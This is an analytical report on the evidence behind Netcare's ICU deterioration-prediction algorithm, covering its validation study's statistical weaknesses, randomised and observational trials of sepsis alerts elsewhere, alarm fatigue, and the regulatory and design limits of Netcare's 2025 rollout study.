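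The risk estimates would also need adjusting. Researchers check calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risks, partly by calculating a slope, which should be 1. The network's slope was 1.26, meaning that its estimates were too close together. Thiele and colleagues consider this close to perfect. A slope above 1 is at least the opposite of the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental quirks of its training data and makes estimates that are too extreme. But Thiele and colleagues measured the slope in a group where almost half the patients deteriorated. Where 10% do, the same estimates would probably be much too high.

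### What happened to the other 6,983 patients

The biggest doubt about the study is over which patients it includes. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for judging medical prediction models, includes questions about whether the choice of patients produced a representative dataset and how the researchers handled missing data.

Thiele and colleagues expected to lose many patients because they required complete records. They believe the gaps are "at least missing at random", meaning that whether a value is missing may depend on things in the record, such as age, but not on the missing value itself. They give no evidence for this, and there is reason to doubt it. Nurses probably check mental state more often in patients who worry them, so complete records may belong to sicker patients. That might explain why 44% of the 173 deteriorated. The 24-hour rule also removes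 anyone who died, left the unit or deteriorated soon after arrival, and a sudden early collapse may be particularly hard to predict.

Even if the assumption holds, it isn't enough to justify dropping patients with missing values. It mainly supports methods that estimate those values from the rest of the record. The paper has no table comparing the 173 patients with the 6,983 others on age, diagnosis and death rate, though one would have helped.

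The researchers used routine records but kept only the patients whose records were cleanest. Their defence, that the algorithm will face routine records in practice, is therefore only half true. On a real unit, the algorithm also has to cope with everyone else, including patients whose sensors fall off. The researchers themselves call the risk of bias from routine data "very high".

### Too few events for a neural network

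Of the 76 patients who deteriorated, 42 were in the training group and 34 in the test group. The number of deteriorating patients in the training group limits how much a model can learn, however many readings each patient has. Thiele and colleagues say that they followed the statistician Frank Harrell's guidelines and had enough patients and events for stable models. Under a common version of Harrell's rule, a model needs 10 to 20 events per candidate input. The training group had 10.5 events for each of the four final inputs but only 6 for each of the seven candidates. The second count is fairer because chance patterns in the data can also affect which inputs are chosen.

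Also, that rule is for regression models, and neural networks usually need more data. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) compared several kinds of model in simulations based on three groups of patients. According to the summary in *Development and Validation of Two Prediction Models for 72-Hour Mortality*, logistic regression did reasonably well with about 10 events per input, while a neural network needed some 200 to 250 to avoid overfitting equally well. For four inputs, this would mean 800 or more deteriorating patients. That requirement may be too strict for a very small network. A network with one hidden neuron has only seven weights to learn from the 42 events, but one with five hidden neurons has 31.

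Harrell also co-wrote *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024), which advises against splitting data the way this study did, because a random split of a small dataset leaves too few patients to build a good model and too few to test it. Collins and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from a trial with 20,207 patients, built models on 70% of each sample and tested them on the rest. In small samples, the AUC in the test group varied widely and was on average lower than that of a model built on all the data. A small split can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is. They recommend building the model on all patients and using resampling to estimate how much the result overstates the model's performance. That would have let Thiele and colleagues use all 76 events for training.

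A common rule of thumb for testing an existing model on new patients is to include at least 100 who have the event and 100 who do not. The 34 and 39 patients here are far fewer. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat the rule as only a starting point, since the right number depends on the model and the setting. They simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model on 100 patients at a time and found that, among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100%. A slope from 73 patients is therefore weak evidence of good calibration.

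Two models with nearly the same AUC can make very different predictions for the same patient. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study of blood clots in the leg, found "similar predictive performances with highly varying predictions for individuals" across neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression. Thiele and colleagues do not report how often their five models flagged the same patients, although they had the data to check.

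### Predicting a score from its own parts

Systolic pressure and breathing rate are inputs to the network and also parts of the qSOFA score. Moons and colleagues ask in their checklist whether researchers assessed the outcome without using the predictors. If researchers did use them, a model can look accurate partly because the same information is used to make the prediction and to check it.

The ten-hour gap reduces this problem somewhat, because the network receives readings from well before the event. If a breathing rate of 21 now often leads to one of 22 later, a nurse might want to know that. But because of the overlap, it is essential to compare the network with a simple rule such as "flag everyone who already has a point." The researchers do not report how well such a rule would have done, or how many patients started with a point. If the rule also had an AUC near 0.8, the network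 would add very little.

Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the same inputs, performed nearly as well as the neural network. This supports the researchers' wish to keep the number of inputs small, but it also weakens the case for using a neural network, since a hospital can print a regression formula on a card and check it by hand.

### Looking back ten hours from an event

For each patient who deteriorated, the researchers found the moment the score reached 2 and judged the prediction from ten hours earlier. At the bedside, nobody knows that moment in advance, so the algorithm has to keep making predictions, including for patients who will deteriorate in three hours, in thirty, or never. *Temporal bias in case-control design* describes the general risk that studies starting with the outcome and looking back will put too much weight on signs close to the event.

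Patients who stay well also pose a problem because they have no event to count back from, and Thiele and colleagues do not explain which moment they used for them. In the Charité study, this choice changed the measured performance of a neural network trained on American intensive care records to predict sepsis. One test compared patients six hours before sepsis with other patients at the end of their stay. This made the task too easy, because patients about to leave intensive care are usually stable. Matching the time points between the groups lowered the AUC on the American data by 0.14.

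On the Berlin data, however, the same matching made little difference at six hours, and looking back gave a lower AUC than judging every hourly prediction (0.61 compared with 0.67). It is therefore hard to know whether the method raised or lowered the Netcare result. More importantly, a result from one chosen moment is a poor guide to the number of alarms in a day. In the Charité study, with the cut-off set to catch 80% of sepsis cases and repeat alarms silenced for four hours, the model produced 0.14 alarms an hour for patients without sepsis, or more than three false alarms per patient per day. Thiele and colleagues tested TCC's algorithm on a single prediction per patient, so their figures don't show whether it would do better or worse.

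The researchers report their best AUCs with data from ten hours before deterioration, but prediction normally gets easier as the event approaches. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, the AUC on the American data rose to 0.92 when the look-back was only one hour. There might be a medical reason for a peak at ten hours, such as treatment that hides the warning signs later on, but chance is a simpler explanation. With 73 patients, an AUC can easily be 0.05 too high or too low, and choosing the best of several time points tends to select one that was high by luck.

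The test result is still fair if the researchers chose the ten hours using only the training patients, but too optimistic if they used the test patients. They do not specify which they used or give the AUCs for other time points. They also switch between predicting deterioration "10 h before onset" and predicting it "within the next 10 h". These are different tasks, and a network that does well ten hours ahead could do worse at five.

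### No patients from outside Netcare, and few authors from outside the companies

All 173 patients came from Netcare, and the Charité study shows that a model can perform worse at another hospital. Its network had an AUC of 0.84 on American patients held out of training, but 0.67 on patients in Berlin. Even for the American score, the network used far more inputs than TCC's, with 48 measurements that change over time and four fixed facts about each patient. In some of the Berlin tests, logistic regression matched or beat the Charité network.

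A model with only four inputs might work better in other hospitals, because heart rate means much the same everywhere while laboratory practices differ, but only a test can show whether it does. Thiele and colleagues agree that the model needs testing on an outside dataset, and they want a separate test of how well it predicts sepsis. Omitting an outside test from a first paper is not a serious fault. Collins and colleagues argue that researchers still developing a model should use all their data to build it, and that outside tests should usually come later, in studies of the patients the model is meant for. For Netcare, such a study could use patients from its own hospitals, provided their data had not been used to build the model and they were not selected for their tidy records.

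Eight of the eleven authors had an affiliation with Netcare or TCC. They disclosed this, declared no conflicts of interest and reported no funding beyond their salaries. According to the list of contributions, Dominik Thiele of TCC did the formal analysis and wrote the software, Alexander Krannich of TCC handled the methods, and Fabian Berger of Netcare prepared the data. The only author with a post at the University of KwaZulu-Natal was Reitze Rodseth, who also works for Netcare, so the university was not an independent check on this study's analysis. However, Vanessa Moll, who has posts at two American universities, took part in the validation, and other researchers can ask for the data. People with an interest in the product made the many small choices the paper leaves unexplained, such as the cut-offs and the time window, but this does not mean that the results are wrong.

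TCC Analytics makes stronger claims in its marketing than the researchers do. In *Machine learning from us for us*, it describes a sepsis algorithm that it demonstrated with Telekom, a telecommunications company, at DMEA, a digital health fair in Berlin. It claims that the algorithm determines "not only whether sepsis will occur, but also when", up to ten hours ahead and about seven hours faster than earlier methods. It gives no data, and this may not be the same algorithm as the published one. The published network produces a single risk estimate with no time attached, and its developers tested it on qSOFA scores, not on sepsis. They also cite an earlier model from another group that predicted sepsis up to ten hours ahead with an AUC above 0.8, which is hard to reconcile with the claimed seven-hour lead over earlier methods.

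### Later work on the model

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of this network on patients from outside Netcare, or description of a newer version. Jandoubi and Akhloufi discussed the network in August 2026, but they repeated the original figures without retesting it. They noted that it uses only a few monitoring variables. Their own model, which also uses laboratory results and radiology reports, had an AUC of 0.90. This figure is not directly comparable with TCC's results because their model predicts a different event (death or the start of drugs to raise blood pressure) in different patients.

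Netcare has since run a study of the algorithm in live use, starting in May 2025. It is unclear whether the software in that study or in the licence application is still the network from the paper. Retraining the network on more patients would be a sensible response to most of the problems with the sample, but it would also change the weights, so the figures from the 73 patients would describe an earlier version.

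## Trials of deterioration alerts in other hospitals, 2017 to 2026

Even a much larger accuracy test than Netcare's would not show whether the algorithm helps patients. A warning saves a life only if it is correct, arrives before the staff would have acted anyway, reaches someone who reads it, and leads that person to start a treatment that works. Other hospitals have been testing alerts for years, mostly for sepsis, and each of these steps has failed in at least one of them.

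Some of an alert's potential benefit is lost at each step, and these losses multiply. Suppose 100 patients are going to deteriorate and an algorithm flags 80 of them. If the staff have already noticed half of those, only 40 of the warnings are for patients they had not noticed. If the staff respond to 30 of the 40 and change the treatment of 20, and the earlier treatment saves one patient in ten, it saves two lives. Raising the algorithm's sensitivity from 80% to 90% would increase the number of lives saved to 2.25. Getting the staff to respond to all 40 warnings would increase it to about 2.7. The numbers are invented, but they show why improving an algorithm's AUC may help patients less than improving how staff respond to its alerts.

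### The Epic Sepsis Model: flags that came after the doctors

The American company Epic built a sepsis model into the hospital record software it sells. Many hospitals began using the model before anyone outside Epic had published a test of it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It flagged 18% of all stays but identified only 33% of those with sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis (its positive predictive value). *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, still cites these figures as a warning against using such tools untested.

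According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a later analysis found that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, so the last would be barely better than guessing. The model had partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors were already worried.

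Epic has since overhauled the model, so these results describe an earlier version. The problem they exposed is still relevant to Netcare, though in a milder form. TCC's algorithm uses only vital signs from monitors, so its predictions cannot draw on doctors' test orders. But treatment can affect those vital signs, and the algorithm's published test did not record when staff first became concerned.

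### TREWS: quick answers and slow ones

Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, and Bayesian Health now sells it. Its best-known study covered about 590,000 patient encounters. TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases in that study, according to Medical Device Network. Among patients with sepsis, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician responded to the alert within three hours than when the response took longer, a relative reduction of about 18%.

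Every patient in this comparison had an alert. The researchers compared quick responses with slow ones, but did not assign the speed at random. A doctor may respond quickly because the patient is already under investigation for sepsis, or slowly because the ward is overwhelmed or the symptoms are confusing. Each of these can affect survival with or without an alert. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but the adjustment can't account for relevant differences missing from the records.

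Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, showed how badly this could go wrong. They took emergency department records from two American health systems and added simulated alerts at times decided by coin flips. They then put 60% of the sepsis patients who already had a blood lactate result above 1 mmol/L at the time of the "alert" into a "study" group, and all the other sepsis patients into a "control" group. Doctors often order lactate when they suspect sepsis, so the study group consisted of patients whose investigation was already under way.

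The random alerts saved no one, yet the death rate was lower in the study group than in the control group, at 3.3% versus 6.4% in the first health system and 3.6% versus 5.1% in the second. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, existing illnesses, lactate level and severity scores. It disappeared only when they adjusted for whether anyone had measured lactate at all.

The TREWS researchers replied that the exercise assumed unrealistic behaviour by clinicians, which did not match their data. Their objection has some merit, because Nemati and colleagues built in the bias by using lactate to form the groups. Two of the critics also co-founded Healcisio, a startup with its own sepsis algorithm. Still, the exercise shows that a mortality gap of this size can arise without any benefit from the alert. Only a randomised trial could show how much of the TREWS gap arose that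 way.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the sepsis part of TREWS on 30 April 2026 (FDA, *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, 2026). Bayesian Health (2026) announced it on 12 May as the first clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor. The official summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), relies on an accuracy test with 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. This test was separate from the mortality study, to which Medical Device Network credited the clearance. In the accuracy test, the device flagged 185 of the 233 encounters with sepsis (79.4%) and left 6,715 of the 7,499 others unflagged (89.5%).

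The device missed the test's target for sensitivity, which required the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 80%. The interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA still accepted that the device's overall performance was "substantially equivalent" to that of an older product, which makes a single prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, apparently before or after. The results therefore show little about how many warnings came early, and they don't show whether the warnings saved lives.

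### Randomised trials in intensive care

Of the algorithms tested in randomised trials, the one most similar to Netcare's tool was made by the American company Dascena. Researchers tested it from December 2016 to February 2017 in two intensive care units in San Francisco with 32 beds in total. It needed only blood pressure, heart rate, temperature, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and age, but also used laboratory results when they were available. Each hour it produced a score from 0 to 100, and a score above 80 triggered a phone call to the nurse in charge.

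The researchers randomised 142 patients. The hospital's existing rule-based sepsis detector monitored all of them, and the algorithm also monitored 67. Six of those 67 died in hospital (9.0%), compared with 16 of the other 75 (21.3%). The average hospital stay was 10.3 days with the algorithm and 13.0 without it.

A drop in mortality of 12 percentage points would be very surprising, and there are good reasons to doubt that it was that large. The 95% interval, calculated from the counts, runs from about 1 to 24 points. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can only detect a benefit from the algorithm. With the usual two-sided test, the p-value for length of stay would double from 0.042 to about 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

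It is also hard to believe that earlier antibiotics explain the whole difference in deaths. At the control group's death rate, about 14 of the 67 patients would have died, so the algorithm would have prevented eight deaths. Only 31 of the 67 received antibiotics, on average 2.76 hours earlier than control patients who received them. Earlier treatment would have had to save about one in four of those 31. Some benefit is possible, but much of the difference was probably due to chance.

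*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) summarises two earlier trials in intensive care, neither of which found an effect. One, with 442 patients, tested an automatic alert based on modified SIRS criteria. The alert made no difference to how soon patients got new antibiotics, how much fluid they received, how long they stayed or how many died. The other, with 417 patients, tested an electronic tool for assessing and treating sepsis, and neither treatment times nor deaths changed. Clinicians made little use of the tool, so the trial could not test the treatment itself.

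NAVOY Sepsis, from the Swedish company AlgoDx, is designed for intensive care. It uses four hours of vital signs, blood gas measurements and laboratory results to predict sepsis three hours ahead. In a trial in Malmö, researchers randomised 304 patients to either visible alerts or silent predictions that staff never saw. The silent group let researchers measure accuracy without the alerts influencing treatment. The algorithm had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. If 10% of patients developed sepsis, about 29% of its alerts would be correct.

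The published NAVOY result concerns accuracy, and 304 patients are far too few to show an effect on deaths. If an alert reduced deaths in intensive care from, say, 15% of patients to 13%, that would be a very good result, but a trial would need about 9,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The three trials that compared outcomes in intensive care had about 1,000 patients in total.

An alert may also add less in intensive care than on a general ward, because a trained nurse nearby is already watching the monitor.

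### SCREEN: what the alert did

The largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert, SCREEN, took place on general wards. Published in the medical journal *JAMA*, it covered 60,055 admissions to five Saudi National Guard hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The software, which used no machine learning, issued an alert when a patient's records over 12 hours contained at least two of the three qSOFA criteria, the same threshold that TCC's algorithm tries to predict.

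Nurses on these wards recorded vital signs every four hours and the coma score every twelve, so the software could combine a fast breathing rate from the morning with confusion noted in the evening. A message then appeared on the nurse's screen with a request to tell the doctor, and the nurse in charge of the ward got a sound and a notice on a handheld device. When a doctor next opened the patient's file, they saw a question about whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. Answering "yes" silenced the system for 24 hours, and "no" silenced it for 12. After "remind me later", the question reappeared the next time a doctor opened the file.

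The hospitals also trained staff, set response targets of 15 minutes for nurses and 30 for doctors, and showed ward managers the response times on a dashboard. SCREEN tested the alert together with considerable management pressure, so a hospital that installed only the software should not expect the same result.

The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which wards start getting the alert on randomly assigned dates. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the alert. The researchers divided 45 wards into nine groups of five. For the first two months, the software ran in every ward without showing alerts. Then one group switched to visible alerts roughly every two months until all had switched. The researchers could compare wards that had started with those still waiting, and each ward with its own past.

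The trial's weakness is that most of the unscreened patients came early and most of the screened patients came late, so the effect of anything else that changed in between can look like an effect of the alert. The COVID-19 pandemic began about five months into the trial. The hospitals turned some wards into intensive care units, which the researchers excluded for as long as that lasted, and others into COVID-19 wards, which stayed in the trial. Two wards dropped out altogether.

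### How 3.2% against 3.1% became a 15% reduction

According to the appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, 937 of 29,442 screened patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 unscreened patients (3.1%). The unadjusted difference rounds to 0.0 percentage points (95% interval, 0.2 points fewer deaths to 0.3 points more). After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with screening (relative risk 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93).

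Both can be true. Suppose screening cuts deaths by 15% on every ward, but twice as many screened as unscreened patients are on COVID-19 wards, where mortality is three times as high.

| | Not screened | Screened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wards | 180 of 9,000 died (2.0%) | 136 of 8,000 died (1.7%) |
| COVID-19 wards | 60 of 1,000 died (6.0%) | 102 of 2,000 died (5.1%) |
| All wards | 240 of 10,000 died (2.4%) | 238 of 10,000 died (2.4%) |

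The totals are nearly identical because the sicker patients offset the benefit. Comparing wards of the same type recovers the 15%. The trial's statistical model made this comparison with more variables, accounting for the hospital, the individual ward, the period and whether the ward was a COVID-19 ward at the time. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021), completed while the trial was still running, set out this model.

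COVID-19 might explain the size of the correction. If screening cut deaths by 15%, the screened patients' mortality would have been about 3.7% without it, 0.6 points higher than the unscreened group's. COVID-19 was a diagnosis on admission for 11.8% of screened patients and 5.2% of the others, a gap of 6.6 points. That gap would produce the whole 0.6-point difference if patients with COVID-19 had a mortality about nine points higher than everyone else, which is quite plausible for 2020 and 2021. More of the screened patients also had weakened immune systems (22.7% compared with 15.8%), though the groups were similar in age and burden of chronic illness.

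Only 14.6% of the screened patients met the alert's criteria, compared with 17.6% of the unscreened patients, though the screened share should have been higher if those patients were sicker. Two things could explain this. COVID-19 often lowers blood oxygen, which qSOFA doesn't include, and nurses may record things differently once their entries can trigger alerts. Still, the difference casts some doubt on the adjusted result.

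Another concern is that the plan treated period as a random effect. The model therefore treats the periods as scattered around an average and pulls its estimates towards that average, which can leave part of a steady trend uncorrected. If survival was improving on all wards for other reasons, such as better treatment of COVID-19, the analysis could attribute some of that improvement to the alert.

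The adjusted result is also surprisingly large for such a modest change in care. It implies one death avoided for every 206 patients screened. About 30 of those 206 would have had an alert. Judging by the differences between the groups, screening would have led to two or three more of the 30 receiving intravenous fluids within 12 hours, and two or three more starting a new antibiotic at some point on the ward. This calculation leaves out patients who got the same treatment but sooner, and they may account for much of the benefit. Even so, the true effect is probably smaller than 15%.

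Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* goes further and argues that the trial should not change what hospitals do. It relies heavily on the unadjusted figures, which is hard to defend because, as the article explains, the trial's two groups come from different stages of a pandemic. Its objection to the trial's outcome measure is stronger. The researchers counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

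The other outcomes were mixed. After adjustment, screened patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure less often (relative risk 0.86) and picked up fewer multidrug-resistant bacteria. But they had 24% higher odds of an emergency call of the kind used for cardiac arrest, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or a similar treatment, and 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often multiplies after antibiotic treatment. More *C. difficile* infections would be expected if alerts led to more antibiotic use. The extra emergency calls are hard to reconcile with fewer deaths, and may be another effect of the pandemic.

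SCREEN offers some evidence that responding to a qSOFA score of 2 helps patients on general wards, but it included no intensive care units. The trial used a simple rule that applied only after a patient had reached that score. To justify its cost, a neural network that predicts the score ten hours ahead would have to do better than this rule.

### Other results from wards and emergency departments

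CONCERN, an American system that detects signs of worry in nurses' record-keeping, produced a stronger mortality result in 2025. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to take extra measurements and write more notes, often before the measurements look abnormal. In a year-long trial covering 60,893 hospital stays, researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems to see CONCERN's risk level or to work without it. The risk of death at any given moment was 36% lower in the units that saw the risk level (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.78).

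Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely in the CONCERN units, which suggests that the system might work by prompting staff to move patients to where they can get more help. A tool like Netcare's can't help in this way while it is used only in intensive care, because its patients are already there. CONCERN also relays what nurses have already sensed to doctors who may not have heard it, which is almost the opposite of detecting what staff cannot see.

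Studies without randomisation tend to favour alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 review, combined 18 studies that reported deaths and found a relative risk of death of 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91) with alerts. Many such hospital studies compare outcomes before and after an alert was introduced. Arabi and colleagues point out that this comparison can mislead, because an alert finds milder cases that doctors would previously have missed. When these cases are added to the sepsis statistics, the death rate among sepsis patients falls even if nobody's treatment has improved.

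Long-term trends can also mislead. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) followed 718,000 patients in four English hospital groups from 2010 to 2020. After hospitals introduced sepsis screening tools, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower, but some of that fall had begun earlier. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, mortality fell significantly in two of the three groups that had introduced a tool. This is reasonable evidence for screening, though the tools differed and one was on paper.

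There are still few solid studies. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, found eight primary studies of sepsis recognition programmes fit for full review and 36 before-and-after studies with no separate comparison group. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of machine learning in emergency departments, found that only three of 11 studies had measured patient outcomes or treatment. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert and about 60% without it. After three hours, the gap had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points.

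### How many alerts staff will answer

Nurses and doctors who get too many false alarms start to ignore all alarms, which is known as alarm fatigue. The measured figures for false alarms vary enormously, but they are only roughly comparable because they come from different hospitals and measure slightly different things.

| | Alerts | Share correct | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | in 18% of hospital stays | 12% of flagged stays | 13% at one health system in 2023 |
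| TREWS | about 25 per 100 encounters | 12% of flags | 89% in an earlier study |
| SCREEN | about 32 per 100 admissions | not reported | 73% of patients with an alert |

Epic's model and TREWS had similar shares of correct alerts, but staff answered TREWS alerts nearly seven times as often, so false alarms alone do not explain the difference. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of it to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, while noting that the two systems differ in many other ways. In SCREEN, the recurring messages and the managers' dashboards surely helped get staff to respond.

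Staff may also acknowledge an alert without acting on it. In SCREEN, nurses and doctors each acknowledged the alert for nearly three-quarters of the patients concerned, but only 14% of these patients had a lactate test within the next 12 hours, compared with 10% when the alert was silent. Often it will have been right not to test, because the patient did not have sepsis, but sometimes staff will have just clicked the message away.

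Wards in SCREEN averaged less than one alert a day while the messages were visible, which is few by the standards of continuous monitoring. At the false-alarm rate in the Charité study, a 20-bed intensive care unit would get more than 60 false alarms a day, on top of the alarms from monitors, pumps and ventilators. No trial has shown that staff keep responding when alerts are that frequent.

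## The study in Netcare's intensive care units, May 2025 to mid-2026

Netcare tried TCC's algorithm in some of its intensive care units, then switched it on in all of them on 28 May 2025 as part of a study of its effects. In August 2026 Netcare called the study successful, but it does not seem to have published any results.

### From a pilot to every unit

Most of what is known about the launch comes from Netcare's press release *Ten hours into the future* (2025), dated the day before. Netcare had built the algorithm into CareOn, where it could read vital signs straight from the monitors. Doctors got a "real-time indicator" of the patient's risk of deteriorating in the next eight to ten hours. The release does not specify whether the indicator was a number on a screen, a coloured flag or an audible alarm, and a busy nurse would respond very differently to each.

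Netcare's only reported observation from the pilot was that the algorithm found a raised risk in patients whose vital signs were not yet abnormal enough to cause concern, which prompted doctors to take the new information into account. This is weak evidence that the algorithm works, because one that flagged patients at random would also pick some who looked fine. Netcare did not report how many of the flagged patients went on to deteriorate, which would be more useful. The algorithm raised many false alarms in the published test, so some of the pilot's warnings were probably false too. Netcare also did not give the pilot's dates or the number of units, patients or warnings.

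When the algorithm went live in every unit, the only public evidence for it was this observation and the test on 73 patients, which Thiele and colleagues had published less than five months earlier. That was thin evidence for such a wide rollout. The direct risk was modest, though, because the most likely harms were wasted staff time and some unnecessary antibiotics. Introducing the algorithm within a study with ethics approval was also a sensible precaution. But Netcare told the public in the same release that the technology was "delivering better and safer care to our patients", a claim the study was supposed to test.

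Based on the release, this is almost certainly the sepsis algorithm Netcare later described to shareholders. According to the release, sepsis is the leading risk the tool should catch, and the tool is the first of its kind in South Africa.

### What "successful" might mean

In May 2026, Medical Brief reported that, according to Friedland, Netcare was already using its own algorithm to detect sepsis hours before symptoms appeared. No figures accompanied this claim or the claim of better outcomes that Netcare made to shareholders that month. In the August release, Netcare used "clinical study" and "clinical trial" interchangeably.

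The public record gives the study's general purpose, start date and setting. It also includes the company's description of the study as "successful", but no figures to support it. It does not give the design, the number of patients, the main outcome, the end date, the ethics committee or the people who did the analysis. The setting is slightly unclear, because the 2025 release mentions only intensive care units and the 2026 release also mentions high care units. A general web search turns up no journal article about the study and no entry for it in a trial register, though such a search could miss a register entry.

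It is unclear in what sense the study succeeded. In 2025, Netcare said the study aimed to measure the technology's impact, which suggests effects on treatment or survival. In 2026, ITWeb reported that the trial had evaluated the algorithm's ability to predict serious complications before they became apparent, which is a measure of accuracy. ITWeb may have been paraphrasing loosely, but if its description was right, the study could have met its goal without showing that the algorithm helped patients.

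A register entry made before the study started would help to settle this, because researchers have to name their main outcome in it. Suppose a team measures ten unrelated outcomes, such as deaths, length of stay and days on a ventilator, and the algorithm affects none of them. The chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team chooses its main outcome afterwards, it can report that one and call the study a success, even in good faith.

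### Permission to test an unlicensed device

Netcare said in the 2025 release that it had embedded the algorithm in CareOn "with approval from" SAHPRA, yet 14 months later it was applying to SAHPRA for a licence to distribute the algorithm. The rules for clinical trials probably explain the apparent inconsistency.

Under Regulation 16 of South Africa's 2016 device rules, reproduced in Acts Online's *Regulations relating to Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices (IVDs)*, nobody may run a clinical trial of an unregistered medical device without authorisation. The text refers to "the Council", SAHPRA's predecessor. According to Deneys' *SAHPRA may soon call up medical devices for registration*, no medical device in South Africa is registered, because SAHPRA has not yet asked manufacturers to register them. Read literally, the rule therefore covers trials of all devices, including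 those that companies already sell legally.

An applicant must submit a study plan, an investigator's brochure summarising what is known about the device, consent documents and the endorsement of a recognised ethics committee. The application must give the number of participants and, where applicable, the software version. The investigator in charge must live in South Africa. The investigators send SAHPRA a progress report every six months during the trial and another within 30 days of its end, and they report adverse events as soon as they can. The device must carry a label limiting it to investigational use.

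Netcare probably used "approval" in its release to mean that SAHPRA authorised the study in 2025. That would fit the release's mention of an ethics-approved study and explain why Netcare still needed a licence in 2026. However, no public document appears to confirm this, and Netcare's sentence links the approval to building the algorithm into CareOn, not to the study. SAHPRA might instead have approved something narrower, such as a change to a product that another company was already licensed to supply.

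If the inference is right, SAHPRA should already hold many of the missing details, including the planned number of patients and the software version, which would show whether the units used the network from the published paper or a retrained one. The authorisation would also have covered a trial, not permanent routine use. In that case, when Friedland said in May 2026 that the group was "already using" the algorithm, either the study was still running or Netcare had some other legal basis for continuing.

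SAHPRA has since set out its expectations in more detail in its *Guideline on Clinical Investigation of Medical Devices* (2025), which came out in September, too late to have guided the launch. SAHPRA asks for proof that the applicant has applied to enter the study in the South African National Clinical Trials Register. It also asks researchers to fix the outcomes, sample size and handling of missing data in advance, and the lead investigator to disclose any financial interest in the product or sponsor. The accompanying form, *Application for Clinical Investigation of Medical Devices* (2025), lists hospitals among the possible sponsors and gives a processing time of 10 to 12 weeks. Applicants get two chances to correct faults, with five working days each time.

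The guideline mentions randomisation as a way to reduce bias but does not require a randomised trial. It also lists historical controls and single-group studies among the designs to consider. Netcare's decision to switch the algorithm on in every unit at once would not have broken these rules, but it did limit what the study could prove.

### The cost of switching on every unit at once

To measure the algorithm's effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened to the same patients without it, which they can do in several ways.

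| Design | Patients without the algorithm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Earlier patients in the same units | Anything else that changed |
| Stepped wedge | Patients in units still waiting to start, and earlier patients | Separating the effect from trends over time |
| Randomised by unit | Patients in other units during the same months | Needs many units |

Every Netcare intensive care unit had the algorithm from 28 May 2025, so none could serve as a control group during the same months unless Netcare hid the warnings there. Nothing in the release suggests that it did. A bad flu season, a new antibiotic policy or a shortage of nurses would have affected every patient in the study. Researchers could only compare these patients with earlier ones, or with patients outside Netcare's intensive care units.

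A comparison with earlier patients can easily mislead if the mix of patients changes. Suppose 5% of surgical patients and 25% of medical patients die in intensive care. If half of the patients are surgical, overall mortality is 15%. If the surgical share rises to 60%, mortality drops to 13%, although the risk within each group is the same. A very good alert might reduce mortality by the same amount.

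Several things changed at Netcare around the launch. In December 2024 a fire at its 358-bed Pretoria East hospital disrupted several wards and seven operating theatres, so Netcare leaves that hospital out of its occupancy comparisons. The group was also converting beds to more specialised uses, while medical schemes, South Africa's health insurers, were moving members to cheaper plans that limit their choice of hospital. The overall mix of patients stayed steady, with surgical cases making up 51.4% of patient days in acute hospitals in the six months to March 2025 and 51.3% a year later. That is reassuring, but the mix in intensive care may still have changed.

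Late May is the start of the South African winter, when pneumonia is more common, so comparing the three months before the launch with the three months after would bias the results against the algorithm. Comparing whole years would remove most of this bias.

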